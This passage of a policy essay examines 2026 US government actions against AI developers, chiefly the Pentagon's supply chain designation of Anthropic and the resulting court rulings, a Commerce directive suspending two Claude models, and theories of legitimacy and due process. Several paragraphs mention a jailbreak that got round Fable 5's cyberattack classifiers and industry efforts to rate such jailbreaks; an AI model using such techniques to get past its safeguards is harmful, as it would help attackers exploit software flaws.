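# Legitimate and neutral government decisions about AI companies: the limits of executive discretion and the institutional alternatives

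## What the US government decided about individual AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the United States government began to decide, one company at a time, whether AI developers could sell or release particular models. The decisions affected frontier labs, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and mainly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. No federal statute required developers to get permission before releasing a model, so officials relied on powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, such as military purchasing and export control, and on requests that had no legal force.

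The US government routinely makes decisions about single companies. The Food and Drug Administration approves one company's drug and rejects another's, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft separately. In both fields, Congress has set out in law who decides and by what test, the agency gives reasons, and the losing company can go to court. There is now debate in American politics about how many of these safeguards a decision about an AI model needs, and which institution could provide them. Most of the arguments refer to a few events between January and November 2026.

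### Rules and individual decisions

A general rule applies to everyone who fits a description, for example by requiring every developer of a model above a certain size to publish a safety plan. An individual decision applies to a named party, for example by barring one company from selling a particular model. American law has long treated the two differently, and the Supreme Court drew the distinction in two cases about property in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged particular landowners for paving a street, and the Court held that they had a right to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 per cent, and the Court found no such right. When a rule affects everyone, everyone has a reason to complain to their representatives. A party that officials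 single out lacks that broad support and has to rely on procedure: notice of the charge, a chance to answer it, and a judge.

To make a general rule, federal agencies normally publish a draft, take comments, and then publish the final text with their reasons. But by mid-June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, the administration was shaping the AI industry mostly through company-specific interventions, voluntary frameworks and executive actions, with few published standards.

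Officials can act on a single company in several ways. As a customer, the government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and it can refuse a contract or insist on its own terms. A security designation goes further, since it bars a supplier from some or all government purchasing and tends to frighten other customers. The Commerce Department also administers export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to listed goods, software or technology. Sharing technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so the department can apply the controls to a product that never leaves the country. Officials can also make an informal request, which isn't binding, but a company that refuses has to consider how the government might then use its other tools.

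### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Most of what is public about the first of these decisions comes from litigation, especially the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was only a contractual limit, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

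In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On January 9, 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth set a general rule for all suppliers, ordering officials to write an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

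At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that the department's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

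Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic understood that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that the company could not "in good conscience" grant what the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with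 it, military or otherwise.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The State Department, the Treasury and others followed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude.

Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk afterwards, on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it a day later. By then Michael had written that Anthropic's conduct had turned a manageable negotiation into "an unacceptable national security threat". Yet on the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems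 within 180 days.

Michael's memorandum sets out the government's stated reasons. He argued that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the department with a black box controlled by "a hostile party". He also objected to terms of service that limited the department beyond what the law required. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. The last complaint concerns an Anthropic executive's remarks to a contractor. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the contractor Palantir and to the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.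 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's detailed account of the later appeals ruling. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The department disclosed little evidence for the technical risk. The Northern District of California record did not describe how Anthropic might access or alter a deployed model. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a version of Claude once the department or its contractor has installed it. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic's leadership was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic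 might deliver a "poisoned" new version. On the approval role, Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two prohibitions if the department telephoned for authorisation.

Anthropic told the court that over a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm, and that the measures in full would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

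### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the March 3 determination on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" a system |
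| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, September 25, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Designation set aside | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

On March 26 Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in California, temporarily suspending the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. She left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined Anthropic's request to suspend the parallel designation under the 2018 act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against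 judicial management of how the department obtains AI in an active military conflict, according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California gave final judgment on August 27, ruling for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She relied on the timing of the government's actions. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department recording a supply chain concern, and the private negotiations had stayed courteous. The government threatened designation only after the disagreement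 had reached the newspapers, and it punished the company the day after Amodei's public statement. It argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not shown this, partly because its own lawyers now argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, in which case signing on February 27 would not have protected the company.

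She also ruled on procedure and on the statute. The department had given Anthropic no notice or hearing before acting. Section 3252 requires the secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department conceded procedural errors but argued that they had done no harm. Nothing in section 3252 allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. She noted that the factual basis for the designation dated from one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Anthropic lost one claim outright, that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority, because it had not argued the point fully enough.

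The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, made the case for the department the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepted that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". He objected that Lin had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

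Four weeks later the appeals court took a view closer to Thayer's. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The legal question was what it means to "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority used ordinary dictionary definitions, under which to manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and to deny is to decline to grant. CCIA is a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side. A company can meet those definitions without a bad motive. Katsas considered it enough that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version.

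It also rejected Anthropic's argument that the company has no remote switch. The department needs new versions, Katsas wrote, and cannot rely on systems "that remain trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny reports the rest of the reasoning. Any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because the department sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, received a response, and rejected the company's arguments on June 3. The secretary could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

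Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress had subversive and deceptive acts in mind, and that an honest contractor who openly enforces the terms of a contract commits no such acts. She added that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has the narrower definition. On free speech, the two courts reached opposite conclusions about cause from much the same events, although Lin also reviewed the two social media posts of February 27, which contain the clearest hostility.

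On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supported the statutory argument, saying that the dictionary meanings the court relied on fit poorly with Congress's words about the threats it had in mind. The full court had not ruled by November 20, when the legal magazine Lawfare last covered the request. Morse (2026), writing there in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

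### Executive Order 14409

While one part of the government was defending the claim that Anthropic was a security risk, other parts were working with the company. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Mythos could find security flaws in software, which can then be either repaired or exploited. Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available outside the company, and on April 17 Amodei had discussions at the White House that the company called "productive and constructive." The Northern District of California record includes news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos.

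Mythos also prompted the White House to work towards a policy for frontier models in general. An early draft of an executive order provided for 90 days of government review before release. Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Media reports said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, played a part in the rejection. He dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days. Trump signed the revised order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

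Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the procedure that Trump's order sets up. A developer is supposed to approach the government while a model is still in development. The NSA then assesses the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" against a benchmark whose details are classified, and determines whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access may last, or specify when anyone else may use the model. Just Security reads the 30 days as running only up to release to the partners, and considers newspapers mistaken in describing a 30-day review before public release.

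The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are responsible for setting up the tests. The Brennan Center pointed out that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and had no Senate-confirmed head. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role, which is a little odd, because Commerce houses the government's specialist unit for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates advanced AI models, largely through voluntary agreements with the companies that make them, and has no power to license or block a model. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025.

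The whole procedure is voluntary, and Trump's order disclaims any intention to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also cites no statute. Just Security argued that courts would soon have struck down a compulsory scheme with the same legal basis, since only Congress or an existing statute could have authorized it.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

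Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The bureau acted under a statutory power that the order does not mention. The government did not yet have its own process for testing such models.

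Although the directive concerned foreigners, it ended all public access to both models, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes. This is probably because a company that sells to anyone with an internet connection cannot easily tell which customers are foreign nationals, and a single mistake could be an export violation.

The public learned only the outline of the government's reason. Four days later, the Brennan Center wrote that another company had apparently told the bureau of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities, which foreign adversaries might exploit. It called the concerns "vaguely specified". It also noted the suspicion that the quarrel with the Pentagon had played some part, which allies of the administration denied.

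In the week after the directive, Anthropic was negotiating with the administration over whether the controls could be lifted, Axios reported, while the other leading labs were working out how to comply with the new executive order. The models were available again on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article on the system that grew out of these events. The interruption lasted less than three weeks and, unlike the supply chain designation, produced no court ruling on whether the department had used its power lawfully.

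### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still unavailable, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to the company's announcement. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. Instead it gave a "limited preview" to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" on social media and promised to work with the government towards general availability "as fast as we can".

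The government used no legal instrument, so a court had nothing to review. In the announcement, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI mentioned its "ongoing engagement" with the government and having previewed the model's capabilities for officials beforehand, but no particular danger. On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad one.

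We can only infer why OpenAI agreed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, thinks the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is plausible, though OpenAI might also have welcomed a few extra days of testing or valued good relations with a large customer. It had signed its own agreement to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time Anthropic was expelled.

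### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order had left the details of testing to a "voluntary framework" that officials were to design with AI developers. The administration finalised the framework in early August without publishing it, and CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still unreleased. In mid-October, Conner said outsiders could not determine which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether participating labs may still share their models with foreign governments.

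Under the order the benchmark is classified, which is easy to justify. If the NSA published the hacking tasks it uses to test models, developers could train for the test and attackers could learn what the agency worries about. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rest of the document. A company deciding whether to take part would want to know the procedure, including how long the review lasts, who counts as a trusted partner, and what happens when a developer and the NSA disagree.

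Several senators wrote to the administration for information. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it regards as abuses of executive power, requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which allows anyone to ask a federal agency for documents and to sue if the agency does not produce them. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the organisation's lawsuit is meant to enforce that request. The suit, filed in federal court in Washington on September 1, complains of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. A win would give the public documents, perhaps with large parts blacked out because the act exempts classified material, but would not settle whether the framework is lawful.

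### Why analysts call it licensing

In an ordinary licensing system, a statute makes it an offence to sell a product without a licence, and an agency decides who gets one. De facto licensing means that companies need the government's consent to release a model although no law requires it. Adam Conner makes the fullest argument that the United States has reached this point. He wrote both the Center for American Progress analysis and the Lawfare article, so the two are not independent sources. He concedes that no single step created such a regime but argues that the steps together did, because the government now sets the standards that a model has to meet, has a say in who receives it early, and in practice determines the date of public release. In his view, the June 12 directive gives the other steps their force, because every lab has now seen what Commerce can do to a model that is already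 on sale.

The Brennan Center had come close to the same conclusion in June, before the GPT-5.6 episode. It asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while the government was still testing or still objecting. Under a voluntary arrangement the developer could apparently go ahead, but the Center wrote that developers also know that doing so without the government's approval could bring legal and financial trouble. Just Security, writing about the order itself, considered the incentives to take part as well as the pressure. A large lab may like a system in which it helps write the rules and choose the trusted partners while smaller competitors are left out.

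In the order, the administration answers that its policy is to work "hand-in-hand with American industry" as an alternative to "top-down" regulation, and it rules out reading the framework as a licensing requirement. On that view, OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic complied with an export control, and neither had to apply for a licence. Conner does not dismiss the security concern. He writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. He objects that one president's officials can take such action in secret, under standards no outsider has seen.

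## Legitimacy: when a decision about one company is rightful and accepted

Conner's objection to the way officials acted against Mythos is about legitimacy, which has two meanings. A decision has normative legitimacy if it is rightful, meaning that the people who made it had the right to make it and did so properly. It has perceived legitimacy if the people it affects accept it as rightful. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in describing perceived legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey the authorities, together with trust and confidence in them. Pollsters can measure perceived legitimacy, but deciding whether a decision is rightful requires argument.

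A government decision can be rightful or accepted without being both. In 1942 the US Army removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast on President Roosevelt's authority. Most Americans approved, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy, but in 1988 Congress apologised for it as a grave injustice. By contrast, few lawyers now doubt that the Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, *Brown v. Board of Education*, was rightful, yet about a hundred southern members of Congress signed a manifesto calling it an abuse of judicial power, and many school districts resisted it for over a decade. Similarly, the public could welcome a legally baseless ban on an unpopular AI company, or disbelieve the reasons for a well-founded one.

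### Participation, results and process

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf traced democratic legitimacy to two sources and later applied them to the European Union, where officials make many rules without standing for election. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation through voting and from laws that respond to what they want. Output legitimacy comes from laws that solve citizens' problems. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process of making decisions. She judges that process by whether it works, whether officials have to answer for their decisions, whether outsiders can see how they reach them, and whether it is open to the people concerned.

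A decision to hold back an AI model has input legitimacy if Congress passed a law authorising it. The president's election also gives it some, though probably few voters in 2024 were thinking about model releases. The decision has output legitimacy if it prevents more harm than it causes, which is hard to establish because prevented attacks can't be observed. The legitimacy of the process is easier to check, since anyone can see whether officials gave reasons.

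Schmidt argues that good results can make up for limited public participation, and strong participation for mediocre results, but that a good process can make up for neither weakness. A bad process has a larger effect, because the public begins to doubt both the results and the mandate when officials are oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased. If she is right, a careful hearing would not make a pointless ban on a model legitimate, but suspected favouritism could discredit a necessary ban.

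### Experts and elected politicians

The best-known argument that unelected regulators can be legitimate comes from the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who wrote about European regulation in the 1990s. He started with procedure. An elected legislature creates the agency and sets its aims, the agency follows formal rules and explains its decisions, and courts can review them. The regulator also has expertise and a task narrow enough for outsiders to judge how well it performs. Majone limited his argument to questions of efficiency, where a good answer can leave everyone better off. He thought decisions that take from one group to give to another should stay with elected politicians.

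Andreas Føllesdal and Simon Hix replied in 2006 that most regulatory decisions create losers as well as winners. They argued that even where experts could find the best policy, citizens need a chance to vote the decision-makers out and an opposition that offers a different policy.

With AI models, part of this disagreement goes away once we separate the question of how dangerous a model is, and to whom, from the question of how much danger is acceptable in return for its benefits. The first is a technical question that testing can help answer, and the second is a question of values. American regulators have known this distinction since at least 1983, when the National Research Council advised federal agencies to keep the assessment of risks separate from the choice of what to do about them.

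The repair of Fable 5 involved both questions. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company protects the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. After the June directive, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but they have no special authority to decide how many harmless requests it is acceptable to block to prevent one attack. A hospital's security officer and a software firm may disagree about that.

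The technical question should therefore go to evaluators who have full access to the model and no stake in the result. Such people are scarce because most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She doesn't want company executives to decide, but she also doubts that a federal review shaped by the industry would be independent.

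Elected legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, and officials have a claim only as far as a statute delegates that decision to them. Majone's own test supports this, because the decision shifts burdens from some people to others. Frontier labs deserve a hearing, but they have too much at stake to make the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI but objects that all of Amodei's proposals for regulation benefit Anthropic.

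The two questions can't be fully separated. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An evaluator who reports that a model gives attackers no significant help has already made such a decision. The evaluator also has to choose what to compare the model with. Anthropic compares Fable 5 with what other available models can do, whereas an official might reasonably care about the total danger from all of them. A legislature can limit these choices by setting the comparison and the standard of proof in advance.

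### What a fair process requires

For a decision about one company, a fair process has six parts:

- Authority in law: a statute gives this official the power to make this kind of decision.
- Published standards: companies can find out beforehand what will count against a model.
- Notice: the official tells the company about the planned decision and the grounds for it.
- A hearing: the company can answer with its own evidence, before someone who has not yet made up their mind.
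- Reasons: the official explains the decision and responds to the company's main arguments.
- Appeal: someone independent of the official can overturn the decision.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic defence of governing by known rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, for example by keeping his rules secret or changing them too often to follow. Fuller derived eight requirements from these failures: rules should be general, public, forward-looking, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should follow them. In Fuller's view, a ruler who fails completely at any one of these has not made law. H. L. A. Hart, his main critic, replied that a wicked government could satisfy all eight, so they cannot be enough to make its decisions rightful.

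Fuller also doubted that agencies allocating scarce goods, such as broadcasting licences, could work within these limits. That exception does little to justify a secret test of AI models, since approving one company's model does not leave fewer approvals for other companies.

The case for notice and a hearing rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing written evidence, and he argued that it should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. Roughly, an extra safeguard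 is due when the loss to the person, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of error, exceeds the burden on the government. Eldridge lost, partly because medical reports are fairly reliable and because he could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won.

### Does a fair process make people accept a decision?

Many psychologists believe that a fair process also helps people accept decisions they dislike. The classic evidence is in *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler 1990), which reports telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and second interviews with 804 of them a year later. Tyler asked about their dealings with the police and courts and how far they obeyed the law. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to comply, and those who judged the procedures fair tended to see the authorities as more legitimate. Being able to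 state their side to neutral, honest officials seemed to matter more to them than winning.

A survey like this has trouble separating the process from the result, since someone who wins in court may call the court fair because she won. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) varied both in 28 Swedish experiments. In some, participants read about a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In others, real school classes received about $290 each to donate to charity or spend on a party, and the experiments varied how the class decided. Getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. Getting the outcome they preferred also made people rate the procedure as fairer in 25 of the 27 main experiments.

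The last experiment used a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a live controversy, whether towns could ban begging. A favourable outcome had an effect of 0.416 on acceptance. Holding a referendum instead of letting elected councillors decide had an effect of 0.024, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Twelve of the experiments compared better and worse versions of the same procedure, and only one of the improvements, neutrality, clearly raised acceptance overall. This result is particularly relevant to decisions about a single company. The experiment involved 210 pupils, and the researchers either stayed neutral or forced a second vote to help the side that had lost the first. Neutrality raised acceptance by 0.135. In another experiment, giving pupils a say before an expert decided made the process seem fairer but hardly changed whether they accepted the decision. These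 results weakly support Schmidt's view that the harm from bias is greater than the benefit of good procedure.

Most of the Swedish participants were high school students, and the experiments concerned policies that affect many people at once. Esaiasson and colleagues note that procedure may matter more when an authority decides an individual's case. Tyler studied such cases, and they are closer to a ruling on one company's model. But companies differ from individuals, since they have lawyers and shareholders and may comply because defiance is expensive. These studies give little reason to expect that a hearing would have reconciled Anthropic to losing its two best models. Esaiasson and colleagues leave open the possibility that fair procedures could still build trust in the deciding body over many cases.

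### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans have little confidence in either the government or companies to handle AI well. In February 2026, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate its use effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). When a Fox News survey asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

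In a Morning Consult survey of 1,501 U.S. adults in May 2026, 54 per cent had a lot of or some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 41 per cent for state governments and 36 per cent for Congress. Washington AI Network published the results in *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) on the day of a gala that Anthropic and Microsoft helped to sponsor. The results were not flattering to the sponsors, since only 13 per cent of respondents trusted the heads of AI companies a lot.

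Polls also show strong support for outside checks. In September, 86 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and ended the day before the Fable directive. They preferred compulsory government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. The institute favours stronger regulation, and its questionnaire mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks before this question, which may have raised the figure.

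Pollsters have asked less about the treatment of a single company. On February 25, two days before the Pentagon's deadline, Morning Consult (2026) surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Forty-seven per cent said penalising Anthropic was government overreach, and 29 per cent said it was necessary for national security.

Trust also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from Biden to Trump, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage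 on the issue. A body that kept the public's trust when the presidency changed hands would therefore have an advantage. The polls can't show that any body would keep it, because "independent scientists" is an abstraction, and a real regulator would have named members with critics of their own.

### The Fable directive, item by item

Most of the detail about the June 12 directive comes from Anthropic, an interested party, because the government did not publish its letter.

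The department probably had some legal authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that act, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent chip exporters such letters about particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented. Whether the act allows such a broad order is debatable, and outsiders cannot properly assess the question until the department names its legal basis. Doing so seems unlikely to help an enemy, since the statute is public.

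No published standard existed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic later conceded that neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to rate a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The government could publish criteria like these and keep the tests classified, so security is a weak excuse for having no published standard. Lack of time is a better excuse, since the executive order was only ten days old.

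The letter took effect immediately, without notice, three days after the models' release. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The security argument is much stronger here. If a model on public sale helps people break into computers, each hour may matter, and American law allows officials to act first in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let health inspectors seize and destroy food they considered rotten, leaving the owner to sue afterwards. But warning is most dangerous when the target can use it to evade the order, as the owner of a bank account can by moving the money before a freeze. Anthropic could hardly hide Fable 5, and the government would have lost little by telephoning that morning.

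Anthropic also had no hearing beforehand. On the day of the directive, it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Over the next two weeks, it examined the underlying report with the government and with Amazon, whose researchers had found the technique. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried reproduced the one demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, a day of technical discussion might have prevented a mistake that affected hundreds of millions of users, which is a strong reason for a hearing under the *Mathews* test. A real emergency would justify holding the hearing afterwards. The two weeks of talks partly served as such a hearing, but Anthropic was making its case to the government that had issued the order.

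Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had reason to keep a working technique secret until the company could block it, but that reason mostly no longer applied by June 30, when the government lifted the controls and Anthropic published an outline of the technique. The D.C. Circuit has already set a minimum for disclosure in security cases. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a navy site, and the court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Just Security suggested that Commerce also tell the public what kind of threat it saw, how a company could remove it, and whether other models were likely to face the same restrictions.

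Anthropic got its models back by negotiation, without an appeal. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the general statute on judicial review, so in court the company would have had to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI, but it wrote that even such a system, if Congress had created it, would have required public reasoning and a chance to appeal. Anthropic says it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy alone need not prevent an appeal. Speed is a harder problem, because the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic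 sued, which is quick for a federal court.

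## Neutrality: treating like cases alike

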